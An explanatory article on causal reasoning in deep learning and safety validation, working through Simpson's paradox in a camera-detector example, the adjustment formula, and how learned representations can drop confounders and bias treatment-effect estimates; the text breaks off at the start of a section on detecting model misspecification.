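# Causal reasoning in deep learning and causal models in safety validation

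## Prediction, intervention and safety: a worked example

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples. Engineers take a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, feed it inputs whose correct outputs they know, and adjust the numbers until its outputs are close to correct. The trained network can then make predictions, such as how likely it is that a camera image shows a pedestrian or that a patient with a given medical record will recover. Causal inference, by contrast, is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing affects another.

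A safety engineer deciding whether an automated car is fit for the road wants to predict how often its detector will fail. They also want to know why it fails and whether a proposed remedy would help. These are causal questions, and even an entirely accurate prediction can lead to the wrong answer to them. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

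### The camera, the light and the weather

A car carries a camera, and a learned detector picks out objects in the images. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the detector does not report an object that is there. Whether the detector misses an object depends on the weather, which is sunny, rainy or snowy, and on the light falling on the object, which is low, medium or high. The weather affects the detector indirectly, by changing the light, and also directly, presumably because rain and snow blur an object however well lit it is.

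A diagram of this example has three arrows: weather → light, weather → miss, and light → miss. A causal graph is a diagram like this one, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. Here, one equation produces the weather from unobserved noise, one produces the light from the weather and noise, and one produces a miss or a detection from the weather, the light and noise. "Noise" stands for everything the model leaves out, such as street lamps or the colour of a coat. Gansch and colleagues use something in between, a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities at each node. They invented the probabilities to illustrate the logic, so the figures are not evidence about any camera.

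| Weather | Share of all objects | Light: low / medium / high | Miss rate in low / medium / high light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5% / 40% / 55% | 4.0% / 3.5% / 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 20% / 60% / 20% | 7.5% / 7.0% / 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 60% / 30% / 10% | 11.0% / 9.0% / 10.5% |

The overall miss rate is the average of the nine miss rates, weighted by how often each combination of weather and light occurs. The detector misses 3.8% of objects in sun, 7.3% in rain and 10.35% in snow. Weighting these by the frequency of each type of weather (60%, 30% and 10%) gives 5.5%.

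Of every 100 objects, 40 are brightly lit, of which 33 are in sun, 6 in rain and 1 in snow. The detector is expected to miss 33 × 4% + 6 × 8% + 1 × 10.5% = 1.905 of these 40, or 4.76%. The same calculation gives 5.27% for medium light and 8.20% for low light, so the miss rate falls as light increases. An engineer with only these three figures would sensibly propose brightening every image before it reaches the detector.

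The last column of the table contradicts this. In sun, the detector misses a larger share of objects in high light than in medium light (4.0% against 3.5%), and the same is true in rain (8.0% against 7.0%) and snow (10.5% against 9.0%). This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison holds in every subgroup but reverses in the total. Bright objects have a lower miss rate overall because most of them are in sunshine, where the detector works better for reasons that have little to do with light. Weather is a confounder, a common cause of the light and the misses that makes the two correlate beyond any effect of one on the other.

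### The adjustment formula

The engineer needs the miss rate that would result if somebody made all objects bright and left the weather alone. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, written do(light = high). In the structural model, it replaces the equation for light with the constant "high" and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrow from weather to light.

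The adjustment formula turns this into a calculation on recorded data:

P(miss | do(light = high)) = Σ P(miss | light = high, weather = w) × P(weather = w), summed over w = sun, rain, snow.

The ordinary miss rate among bright objects differs from this sum only in its weights. It uses the weather shares among bright objects, P(weather = w | light = high), while the adjustment formula uses the weather shares among all objects.

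| Weather | Miss rate in high light | Share among bright objects | Term, bright objects only | Share among all objects | Term, all objects made bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4.0% | 82.5% | 3.30% | 60% | 2.40% |
| Rain | 8.0% | 15.0% | 1.20% | 30% | 2.40% |
| Snow | 10.5% | 2.5% | 0.26% | 10% | 1.05% |
| Sum | | | 4.76% | | 5.85% |

Making everything bright would therefore raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.85%, although bright objects have a miss rate of only 4.76%. Medium light for everything would give 5.10%, and low light would give 5.75% according to the table. The conference slides by Gansch and colleagues list 4.76% for low light, which looks like a mistake because it repeats the figure for bright objects.

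These averages combine effects that differ by weather. Going from medium to high light raises the miss rate by half a percentage point in sun, one point in rain and one and a half in snow. Each of these three numbers is a conditional treatment effect, the average difference an action makes among cases with given characteristics. Their weighted average is 0.75 points, the gap between 5.10% and 5.85%. Going from low to high light changes the miss rate by only 0.1 points on average, but raises it by half a point in rain and lowers it by half a point in snow. Someone deciding whether to switch on a lamp would want the separate figures for each kind of weather.

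Gansch and colleagues then compare two designs for the pre-processing step. The first follows the correlation and favours high brightness. It leaves bright images bright and lifts a tenth of the dark ones to medium, and the overall miss rate rises from 5.5% to 5.66%. Lifting dark images to medium lowers the miss rate in all three kinds of weather, so the increase must come from medium images that the step brightens. The second design follows the intervention analysis and shifts images towards medium brightness. It brightens a tenth of the dark images, leaves the medium ones alone and darkens 40% of the bright ones, and the miss rate falls to 5.39%.

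Among 100,000 objects, that is roughly 160 more misses with the first design and 110 fewer with the second. The differences are small, and their size means little because the inputs are invented, but the example shows that the sign of the difference can flip. It also assumes that brightening an image in software affects the detector exactly as more light on the object would. A real camera might not meet this assumption, since a digitally brightened image of a dark street is usually noisy.

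### What the calculation takes for granted

The direction of the arrows came from common sense. It could not have come from the data, because correlation is symmetrical and only interventions distinguish one direction from the other. Among missed objects, 34.6% are brightly lit, against 40% of all objects, so learning that the detector missed an object lowers the probability that the object was brightly lit. Forcing the detector to report nothing does not change the lighting, so the share of brightly lit objects stays at 40%.

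Adjusting for the weather was also a choice, and the usual test for such a choice is the back-door criterion. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) sets out its two conditions. The variables adjusted for must not be consequences of the cause, and they must block every path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause. The only such path here is light ← weather → miss, which adjusting for weather blocks. Adjusting for image contrast would be a mistake, because light affects contrast and part of its effect on misses may run through contrast.

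An effect is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. The effect of light on misses is identifiable when the weather is recorded. Without weather records, the data would still show that 40% of objects were bright and that bright objects missed by the detector made up 1.9% of all objects. But the data would not show how many of the other 60% the detector would have missed in bright light, which could be none or all of them. The miss rate under do(light = high) could therefore be anywhere between 1.9% and 61.9%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

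*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses a medical case with the same structure and a more severe reversal. Physicians in a clinic give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, and age also affects recovery. When the example's adjustable coefficient is set to 0.1, 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do. If everyone received the same treatment, 40% would recover with treatment 0 and only 30% with treatment 1. Age is missing from the data, so the analysis can't adjust for it. Recording age would not be enough either, because the adjustment formula needs the recovery rate of younger patients on treatment 0, and no younger patient receives it. The camera example only narrowly avoids this problem, because bright objects in snow make up one observation in a hundred, and the 10.5% in the last row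 of the adjustment depends on them alone.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework most of this literature uses, discusses the same triangle of variables in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He points out that the assumptions of a causal graph lie in its missing arrows, and a triangle has none missing between its three variables. The graph still assumes that no other common cause exists, and data on these three variables can neither confirm nor refute that. If night-time brings both low light and more pedestrians in dark clothes, then time of day is a second confounder and 5.85% is the wrong answer. An engineer can find that out by thinking about roads or measuring more variables, but not by checking how well the model fits the recorded data.

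### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as how often the detector misses an object given that the object is bright. Intervention concerns the result of an action, such as how often the detector would miss objects if we made them all bright. Counterfactuals concern how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether the detector would have seen a cyclist in medium light when it missed her in bright light and rain. We can use information from a higher level to answer questions at lower levels, but a theorem shows that lower-level information does not in general determine the answers to higher-level questions.

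The cyclist's case shows why the third level is needed. In rain, the detector misses 8% of objects in high light and 7% in medium light. To answer a counterfactual, we use what happened to update our beliefs about the noise in this particular case, then change the light and run the equations again. The answer therefore depends on the equations, and different equations can produce the same miss rates. In one model, each object has a fixed number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the detector misses the object in rain if that number is below 0.08 in high light or below 0.07 in medium light. Under this model, a detector that missed the cyclist in high light would have had a 12.5% chance of detecting the cyclist in medium light. If chance instead acts independently at each light level, the probability is 93%.

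Both sets of equations reproduce every figure in the table and predict the same result for every intervention on weather or light. But the probability that the bright light was to blame is 12.5% under one set and 93% under the other, and other equations that fit equally well would raise it to 100%. This is why *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a fully specified causal model as necessary for a definite answer about an individual case, and why it studies the range of answers that remain possible without one. Courts ask the same kind of question when they consider whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action.

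Pearl claimed in 2018 that almost all machine learning sits on the lowest rung of this ladder. He argued that a system stays there as long as it optimizes some property of the observed data, however sophisticated, and makes no reference to anything outside the data. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes a milder claim, that standard models can "generally" handle only observational questions. The qualification matters, because Park and Lee place multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by choosing actions and seeing the reward, on the second rung, since they collect interventional data themselves. A neural network can also estimate the terms of the adjustment formula once a person has decided what to adjust for. The limit concerns the information that goes into a system, and Pearl's argument is strongest against systems that learn from passive records without causal assumptions.

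### Hazards, faults and inadequate functions

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car driving towards a pedestrian it has not detected. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. No safety measure removes all risk. Safety validation means gathering evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low in the conditions where the system is meant to be used.

Engineers long thought hazards came mainly from something breaking. For example, a cable works loose, the image goes black, the detector reports nothing and the car does not brake. The remedy is to find the faults that can start such a chain and interrupt it with, for instance, a second cable or a monitor that detects the black image. The automotive standard ISO 26262 deals with faults of this kind.

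In snow and medium light, the detector in the example misses 9% of objects even with a clean lens and no hardware or software faults. Its function is not good enough for the conditions. This is called a functional insufficiency, and a circumstance that exposes one, here the snow, is a triggering condition. Gansch and colleagues include occlusion and heavy traffic in a larger network with four such conditions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes one branch of the work as searching for hazardous scenarios that arise when driving conditions exceed what a component can do.

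Learned components make the second kind of problem more common in safety work. An engineer can replace a broken cable with a sound one, and everyone agrees on what a sound cable is. A 9% miss rate in snow has no obvious broken part to replace. The training data, the optics and the weather cause it together, and to reduce it an engineer has to know how much each contributes.

Validation questions are therefore largely causal. Koopmann and colleagues list some that traffic researchers ask: which chain of events led to the accident, whether a strong steering manoeuvre could have prevented it, and whether strict speed limits make traffic safer. The speed limit question concerns an intervention, like the question about brightening images. The steering question is a counterfactual, so an investigator needs a model of the particular accident to answer it, as with the cyclist. An average miss rate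 can't answer either question, however precisely it is measured, but a regulator can use it to judge whether the car as it stands is acceptable, provided the weather on the road resembles the weather in the test.

Engineers should test the brightening step directly by running recorded images through the detector with and without it. This is easy and would have exposed the bad design without any causal graph. Other conditions are harder to test. Nobody may lay black ice on a public road as an experiment, and Koopmann and colleagues hold that experiments in real traffic are defensible only if researchers expect, with reasonable certainty, that they will lower the danger or leave it unchanged. Proving grounds and simulators are safer, but their results carry over to real traffic only if interventions work the same way in both settings, which itself needs evidence. Much of what safety engineers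 know about snow and ice therefore has to come from records of ordinary driving combined with assumptions about causes, and they can use only the information those records still contain.

### Learned summaries

Neural networks can also condense records. A camera image consists of millions of numbers. A network reduces them to a much shorter list, often of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and its output depends on the image only through that list. Researchers usually call this learned summary a representation. Networks that process patient files or driving logs form summaries in the same way.

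Training determines what goes into a summary, without anyone choosing item by item. It adjusts the network to reduce prediction error, so the summary keeps information to the extent that it helps reduce that error. Losing a detail carries little or no penalty if the detail contributes nothing to the prediction, or contributes less than another detail that would take up the same space.

Suppose a network compresses driving records to predict a detector's misses, and its summary keeps the light level but drops the weather. It then predicts miss rates of 8.20%, 5.27% and 4.76% for low, medium and high light. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, since the detector misses these shares of objects at each light level, and testing on new records from the same roads would reveal no error in them. But an analyst who treats the summary as a full description of each case and estimates the effect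 of light from it will find that high light lowers the miss rate by half a percentage point compared with medium light, when it actually raises the rate by three quarters of a point. The effect was identifiable from the original records, but the network made it unidentifiable by dropping the weather.

A real network given these records would probably keep the weather, which predicts misses much better than the light does. A confounder that strongly affects the action but only modestly affects the outcome is more worrying, because dropping it barely reduces predictive accuracy but can still bias the estimated effect.

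## Proofs and simulations on what a learned summary loses about causes

### Sufficient summaries

Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient for an unknown quantity if the full data contain no more information about that quantity than the summary does. Suppose someone takes four measurements from a bell curve centred on zero and wants to estimate the curve's width. *Minimising the Expected Posterior Entropy Yields Optimal Summary Statistics* (Hoffmann and Onnela, 2022) notes that the average of the four squared measurements is sufficient for this. It replaces four numbers with one and loses no information about the width, but it does lose the signs of the measurements, so a colleague could not use it to check later whether the curve really is centred on zero.

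Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question it is used to answer. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, express this with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary S of the data X is sufficient for Y if I(S; Y) = I(X; Y). A complete copy of the data is always sufficient, so the useful case is the minimal sufficient summary, which keeps as little information about X as possible while losing none of its information about Y.

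Hoffmann and Onnela note that sufficient summaries of a fixed length, which lose no relevant information, exist only for one family of probability distributions, which includes the bell curve. For more complicated models, finite computing power is generally not enough to verify that a summary is sufficient.

### A summary that drops severity

An invented medical example shows what happens when an analyst uses a summary suited to one question to answer another. Half the patients in a hospital's records are severely ill and half mildly ill, and the doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

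| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who receive treatment | Risk of a bad outcome without treatment | Risk with treatment | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 90% | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Mild | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

Treatment helps both groups, and on average it lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points.

Suppose a network's summary of the records drops severity, as the summary of the driving records dropped the weather. Severe cases make up 90% of the treated patients, whose risk is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%. They make up only 10% of the untreated patients, whose risk is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%. Treatment therefore appears to raise the risk by 13.5 points, an estimate that is 26 points away from the true effect.

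In these records, 32% of severe patients and 9.5% of mild patients have a bad outcome, so keeping severity helps a network predict outcomes. If treatment cut the risk for severe patients to 5% instead of 30%, then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5% of them would have a bad outcome, the same share as among mild patients. Severity would no longer predict the outcome because the doctors would be treating severe illness so well. A summary without severity would then be sufficient for predicting outcomes from patients' characteristics, but an analyst who relied on it would estimate that treatment reduces the risk by 9 percentage points, when the true reduction is 25.

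Severity would still help a network predict the outcome from the characteristics and the treatment together, because untreated severe patients do much worse than untreated mild ones. A summary that is sufficient for this prediction preserves the risk with treatment and the risk without it, and the difference between them is the effect, provided the records contain all the confounders. A summary can lose information about the effect if the network learned it for another task, or if it is too small or too constrained to be sufficient.

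### The propensity score

A very short summary can remove confounding if it keeps the information that predicts treatment. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the propensity score as the probability that a person receives the treatment, given their measured characteristics. They proved that adjusting for this one number removes the bias due to all those characteristics.

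This is because patients with the same score, say 0.7, all had the same 70% chance of treatment, though they may differ in age, blood pressure and a hundred other measurements. Within this group, the treated patients are therefore no older or sicker on average than the untreated ones, so comparing the two is fair. Averaging these comparisons over all scores gives the average effect of treatment. The method does not adjust for unmeasured confounders.

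In the severity example, the score is 0.9 for severe patients and 0.1 for mild ones, so it preserves severity and the adjusted answer is −12.5 points. With richer records, the score would preserve much less of the information in them. A severely ill patient and a mildly ill one who lives next to the hospital might have the same score, although treatment helps the first far more. Adjusting for the score would still give the right average effect but would obscure how much more treatment helps the severely ill patient.

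The prognostic score, which is the predicted outcome without treatment, also works as a summary when the question is how much treatment helped those who received it. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, derive an exact formula that covers both scores and everything in between. For any summary, the error in this effect is

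bias = E[ Cov( m₀(X), r(X) | summary ) ],

where the average and the covariance are over untreated patients. Here m₀(X) is the risk without treatment for patients with characteristics X, and r(X) is how many times more common those characteristics are among treated patients than among untreated ones.

In the example, m₀ is 0.5 for severe and 0.1 for mild patients, and r is 9 for severe and 1/9 for mild. If the summary omits severity, the covariance is 0.32. This matches a direct calculation, in which the effect among treated patients is −18.5 points, because most of them are severe, and the naive comparison gives +13.5, which is 32 points off. The covariance is zero if the summary determines either m₀ or r. The propensity score determines r and the prognostic score determines m₀. The covariance is also zero if the summary loses part of both, as long as the lost parts are uncorrelated.

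### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a formal statement of what it means to compress data for the sake of a prediction. Tishby, who introduced it, proposed choosing the summary that minimises

I(summary; X) − β × I(summary; Y).

The first term penalizes information the summary stores about the input X, and the second rewards information about the target Y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If β is 1 or less, a summary that contains no information is optimal. As β grows without limit, the solution approaches the minimal sufficient summary.

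In the severity example, recording whether a patient is severe takes one bit, and that bit carries only about 0.058 bits of information about the outcome. Keeping severity in full is therefore better than dropping it only if β is above about 17. In the version where treatment works so well that severity no longer predicts the outcome, no value of β justifies keeping it. Neither term of the objective includes the treatment, so the objective gives no extra weight to a variable for being a confounder.

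Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training solves a problem like this by itself. Tishby and colleagues argued that it does, and reported experiments in which a network's layers first gained information about their inputs and then lost some of it. Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurements with other networks and, as Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei recount, found this loss only where the network's units used functions that level off for large inputs, and usually not with the functions common in practice. The objective is also infinite for almost all settings of an ordinary network with continuous inputs, which is a mathematical obstacle. The bottleneck describes what a designer asks for by rewarding compression, but it is not an established account of what every trained network does.

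### When a learned summary is valid

*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives two conditions that a summary must meet before an analyst can estimate conditional treatment effects from it. Here τ(x) is the average treatment effect among patients with characteristics x, and Φ(x) is the summary of those characteristics.

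- The effect among all patients who share the summary Φ(x) must equal τ(x).
- The effect among patients who share a summary must equal the observed difference in outcomes between the treated and untreated patients who share it.

A summary that fails the first condition causes loss of heterogeneity. If the doctors in the example had tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, dropping severity would give an effect of −12.5 points for everyone. This is the correct average, but it hides the difference between effects of −20 and −5. Failing the second condition produces representation-induced confounding bias, which is why dropping severity gives +13.5 points with the doctors' actual choices. Melnychuk and colleagues treat this bias as the main problem because a subgroup average is good enough for many decisions in medicine and policy, whereas a biased estimate is wrong even as an average.

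Which condition fails depends on what the summary drops. A summary can safely drop noise, as well as instruments, which affect the outcome only through the choice of treatment. Dropping a characteristic that affects only the outcome can hide heterogeneity in the treatment effect. Dropping a confounder can make both conditions fail, unless the summary still predicts the outcomes perfectly. In practice, analysts rarely know which characteristics are of which kind.

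If a summary is invertible, meaning that the whole input can be reconstructed from it, patients who share the summary also share all their characteristics, so both conditions hold automatically. The early theoretical guarantees for this family of estimators assumed invertible summaries, but Melnychuk and colleagues found that implementations usually do not enforce this assumption. Only two of the 19 methods in their overview include even an approximate version of it.

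Keeping all of a patient's characteristics is safe, but keeping every feature of a complicated treatment, such as a text, can bias the estimate of its effect. *Contrastive representations of high-dimensional, structured treatments* (2024) considers texts written to sell a product. Some features of a text don't influence the outcome but correlate with a confounder, such as the writer's fondness for the company. Using the whole text as the treatment then biases the estimate even if the analyst has measured every confounder. The paper proposes summarizing the treatment by keeping only the features that influence the outcome.

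### How balancing can delete a confounder

Many estimators add a penalty that grows with the distance between the summaries of treated and untreated patients. This is called balancing, and the motive is reasonable. In a randomised trial the two groups look alike, so a model fitted to one group makes sensible predictions for the other. In hospital records the groups look different, and a network trained on very few untreated severe patients has little data from which to predict their outcomes.

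But the network can also reduce the penalty by discarding the information that distinguishes the groups. In the example, 90% of treated patients are severe, compared with only 10% of untreated patients. Because of this difference, the penalty stays above zero as long as the summary reveals severity. Once that information is gone, the two groups' summaries look alike even though their risks still differ. The more strongly a confounder influences the choice of treatment, the more removing it reduces the penalty.

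### Bounds on the bias

Melnychuk and colleagues propose a check that an analyst can run on any estimator of this kind. They adapt the marginal sensitivity model, which statisticians normally use for confounders that nobody measured. It compares the odds of treatment given a patient's full characteristics with the odds given only the summary, and assumes that for all patients who share a summary

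1/Γ ≤ (odds given the characteristics) / (odds given the summary) ≤ Γ.

The sensitivity parameter Γ is 1 if the summary has lost no information about who receives treatment. An analyst has to guess Γ when confounders are unmeasured. Here the confounders are missing only from the summary, not from the records, so the analyst can estimate Γ from the data.

In the severity example, half of all patients receive treatment, so the odds of treatment given the summary are 1. Given the characteristics, they are 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones, so Γ is 9.

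To estimate what would happen if everyone received treatment, we would reweight the treated patients to match the whole population. Severe patients are 90% of the treated but 50% of everyone, so each should count as 5/9 of a patient. Mild patients are 10% of the treated but 50% of everyone, so each should count as five patients. The analyst can calculate both weights from Γ and the share of patients treated, but without knowing severity, cannot tell which tenth of the treated patients should get the larger weight.

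The bounds cover every possible mix of outcomes in the heavily weighted tenth. If those patients all had good outcomes, the risk with treatment would be 27.5% × 5/9 = 15.3%. If they all had bad outcomes, it would be 10% × 5 + 17.5% × 5/9 = 59.7%. (The published formula is for continuous outcomes. With only two possible outcomes, the boundary of the tenth falls among patients with the same outcome, and the calculation splits them.) The same steps put the risk without treatment between 7.8% and 52.2%. The effect of treatment therefore lies between about −37 points (15.3 − 52.2) and about +52 points (59.7 − 7.8).

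This range contains the true value of −12.5 points, the misleading value of +13.5 and zero, so the summary cannot support a decision either way. The right response is to defer and ask for more information about the patient. Without the bounds, an analyst would have advised against a treatment that helps everyone.

Melnychuk and colleagues prove that the range contains the true average effect for patients who share the summary, and that it is as narrow as the assumption about Γ allows. It can still be wider than necessary, because Γ also grows when a summary drops a harmless instrument. If severity had influenced only the doctors' choices, Γ would still be 9 although the bias would be zero. Checking whether a dropped characteristic is harmless requires estimating the expected outcomes given all the characteristics, and anyone who could do that well would not need the summary.

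A similar objection applies to the bounds. Estimating Γ requires the propensity score given the full characteristics, and Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that this score is enough to remove the bias from the average effect. In the example, an analyst who has the score can calculate −12.5 directly. The bounds are more useful for testing an estimator somebody already relies on than for learning as much as possible from the data.

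### Experiments with deferral

Real records never include what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, so Melnychuk and colleagues tested the bounds on data with simulated outcomes. In their simplest data set, each case has two characteristics, both of which affect the treatment and the outcome. They trained networks on 1,000 cases, tested them on another 1,000, and averaged the results over ten runs. The basic network was TARNet, which summarizes every case in the same way and predicts the outcome under each treatment from that summary. They also tried versions with balancing, reweighting or a penalty for losing information about the input.

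In these data a higher outcome is better, so the ordinary rule was to treat a case if the estimated effect was positive. With the bounds, the rule was to treat if the whole range was positive, not to treat if the whole range was negative, and to defer otherwise. The policy error is the share of non-deferred decisions that differ from the best possible ones.

| Data | Network | Numbers in the summary | Policy error | Policy error with deferral |
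|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | TARNet | 1 | 30.79% | 17.90% |
| Simulated | TARNet | 2 | 9.82% | 6.09% |
| Simulated | TARNet, near-invertible | 2 | 5.64% | 5.62% |
| Infant health | TARNet | 5 | 3.17% | 0.52% |
| Infant health | Balanced variant | 20 | 2.36% | 8.73% |
| Digit images | TARNet | 7 | 11.21% | 8.62% |
| Digit images | Balanced variant | 7 | 16.01% | 35.26% |

The simulated results fit the theory closely. Compressing two confounders into one number tripled TARNet's error. When the summary had two numbers, the network that had to preserve its input did best, and deferral barely improved it, presumably because its summary had lost little. All five versions that used balancing without reweighting did worse than plain TARNet, whether the summary had one number or two.

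Training on more data barely reduced TARNet's error when it used a one-number summary. Its typical error in the estimated effect was 0.95 with 500 training cases and 0.92 with 10,000, while perfect knowledge of the effects would score 0.46. A much simpler method, which uses both characteristics and averages the outcomes of the most similar cases, went from 0.57 to 0.51. These figures include both confounding bias and loss of heterogeneity, and the contribution of each cannot be determined from them.

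The infant health data come from a standard benchmark with 25 characteristics and only 672 training cases. Errors were low without the bounds, and deferral reduced most of them further. The digit data set has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The treatment and outcome depend on each image's brightness, the digit it shows and one extra variable. Deferral helped almost every network on this data set too.

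The exceptions mostly involve one balanced network with a strong penalty. On the infant health data, deferral increased this network's error among the remaining decisions at four of the five summary sizes, including a rise from 2.36% to 8.73% with a 20-number summary. On the digit images, the error more than doubled at the smallest summary size. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute the infant health result to excessive balancing and the small sample, but the small sample can't explain the digit result. The proof that the range contains the truth assumes exact values for Γ and for the distribution of outcomes. The experiments estimate both with neural networks, and errors in those estimates could produce ranges that exclude the truth.

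The lower error does not by itself show that the bounds are accurate, because any sensible rule for skipping hard cases lowers the error among the cases that remain. The experiments also could not directly check how often the bounds contain the true effect for a given summary, because that effect is too hard to compute even in simulated data.

### When balancing helps

Balancing sometimes helped. One balanced network reduced the policy error on the infant health data from TARNet's 3.17% to 1.93%, but the same network with the same penalty raised it on the digit images from 11.21% to 24.55%. In *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on where the two groups of patients fail to overlap.

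Training to predict outcomes stretches a summary in regions where outcomes vary a lot, which makes the variation easier to fit. Balancing squeezes the summary in regions where nearly everyone receives the same treatment. The two are compatible only if outcomes and effects vary little in the regions that balancing squeezes. The ideal case is an instrument, such as the choice of hospital when one hospital treats almost everyone and another almost no one, but patients given the same treatment do equally well at both. Leaving out the hospital then improves the summary. Severity is the opposite case, since it determines both who receives treatment and how much the treatment helps. Melnychuk and colleagues judge that, of their four test collections, only the infant health data can be assumed to have the favourable pattern, and balancing did help there. They advise against balancing unless an analyst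 has reason to expect this pattern.

Their alternative uses the summary only to describe how the effect varies between patients, although a summary is usually also used to correct for confounding. A network first learns the summary by predicting outcomes. The analyst then corrects for confounding with the propensity score and expected outcomes, both estimated from the full characteristics, and uses the summary only in the last step. If the summary had dropped severity, this method would report −12.5 points for everyone, losing the heterogeneity but avoiding the confounding bias. On 77 benchmark data sets with simulated outcomes, the method beat the various balanced networks in 60% to 81% of runs.

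### The case for compression

A summary that loses information can still be useful because it makes estimates less variable in small samples. In a sample of 100 patients from the severity example, only about five are severe and untreated, and the estimate for severe patients depends heavily on those five. The standard error of the adjusted effect, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is about 13 points, compared with 8 points for the naive comparison that ignores severity. But the naive comparison also has a bias of 26 points, which outweighs its extra precision. If severity had affected only the choice of treatment, ignoring it would have caused no bias.

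Clivio and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure the mismatch between treated and untreated patients by the average of r(X)² among the untreated, which is 1 when the groups match perfectly. In the example, this average is 8.1 when severity is included and 1 when it is left out. Summarising never increases the average, and a large value limits how precise any standard estimator can be. They say this is, to their knowledge, the first mathematical proof of the old advice to leave out variables that predict only the treatment.

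Melnychuk and colleagues' 2025 experiments also support compression. On the same 77 data sets, their correction improved TARNet's estimates of the treatment effect in 67% to 69% of runs when the last step used the learned summary, but in only 7% to 19% when it used the original characteristics. They expect such gains where the effect depends on a few underlying features, for example when a tumour's size, shape and density contain everything relevant in an X-ray, but they say an analyst needs background knowledge to support the assumption that it does.

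Clivio and colleagues ran simulations with 500 cases and 1,000 characteristics, of which only 20 mattered. In the hardest setting, where treated and untreated cases differed most, a standard regression on all the characteristics had a typical error of 1.26. Replacing the characteristics with an estimated prognostic score reduced this to 0.89, and a summary halfway between the prognostic and propensity scores reduced it to 0.46, but the propensity score alone raised it to 1.62. When the researchers deliberately used an unsuitable model for the outcome, all the errors except the propensity score's rose sharply, and the propensity score became the best summary. Most of the error in these simulations was bias. Compression often helped by reducing that bias, not through the lower variance that the theory emphasises, since estimates based on summaries varied somewhat more than those based on all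 the characteristics.

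## Simulations of lost information about rare events and unfamiliar inputs

### Two stopping distances with the same mean

Suppose a car needs 30 m to stop on average, both on a wet road and, at a lower speed, on a road with patches of ice. Stopping distances are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 m on the wet road and 5 m on the icy one. An obstacle 40 m ahead is ten standard deviations beyond the mean on the wet road, so the chance of a collision is negligible. On the icy road, it is two standard deviations beyond, and the chance is about 2.3%.

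A network trained on squared error predicts 30 m for both roads. If it predicts a distance a, its expected squared error is the variance of the stopping distance plus (30 − a)². The prediction doesn't affect the variance, so the error is smallest when a is the mean, 30 m. Information about the ice doesn't reduce this error, so the network's summary can drop it. More data of the same kind would not change this.

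The best prediction depends on the loss. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) lists losses that lead a network to return the variance or a chosen quantile. The loss for the 99% quantile adds 0.99 for each metre the prediction is too short and 0.01 for each metre it is too long. The best predictions are then 32.3 m on the wet road and 41.6 m on the icy one, so the network's summary must differ between the two roads.

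Predicting the mean and variance together also distinguishes the roads, but it gives a collision probability only if the shape of the distribution is known. A car that needs 40 m to stop one time in five and 27.5 m otherwise also has a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 5 m, and it reaches the obstacle 20% of the time. Quantiles avoid assumptions about the shape, but high quantiles rely on few cases, since only about ten of every 1,000 recorded stops lie beyond the 99% quantile.

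An engineer can also weight errors by their consequences. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake early whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. Here, that is true only on the icy road. A network trained with these weights needs to keep only enough information to make that decision. Its summary may be inadequate for an obstacle at another distance or for a regulator who weighs the two errors differently.

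Even a network that outputs a full distribution can match the overall collision rate while being wrong about each road. This happens, for example, if half of all stops occur on each road and the network predicts a 1.1% collision risk for every stop. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) illustrates the same problem and proposes checking predictions separately within subgroups. This works only if the data include the relevant characteristic, in this case whether the road was icy.

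### Detecting a wrong model

The summary in the stopping example drops information about risk. A summary can also drop the evidence that the model behind it is wrong. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, using a setting where they could calculate the right answer.

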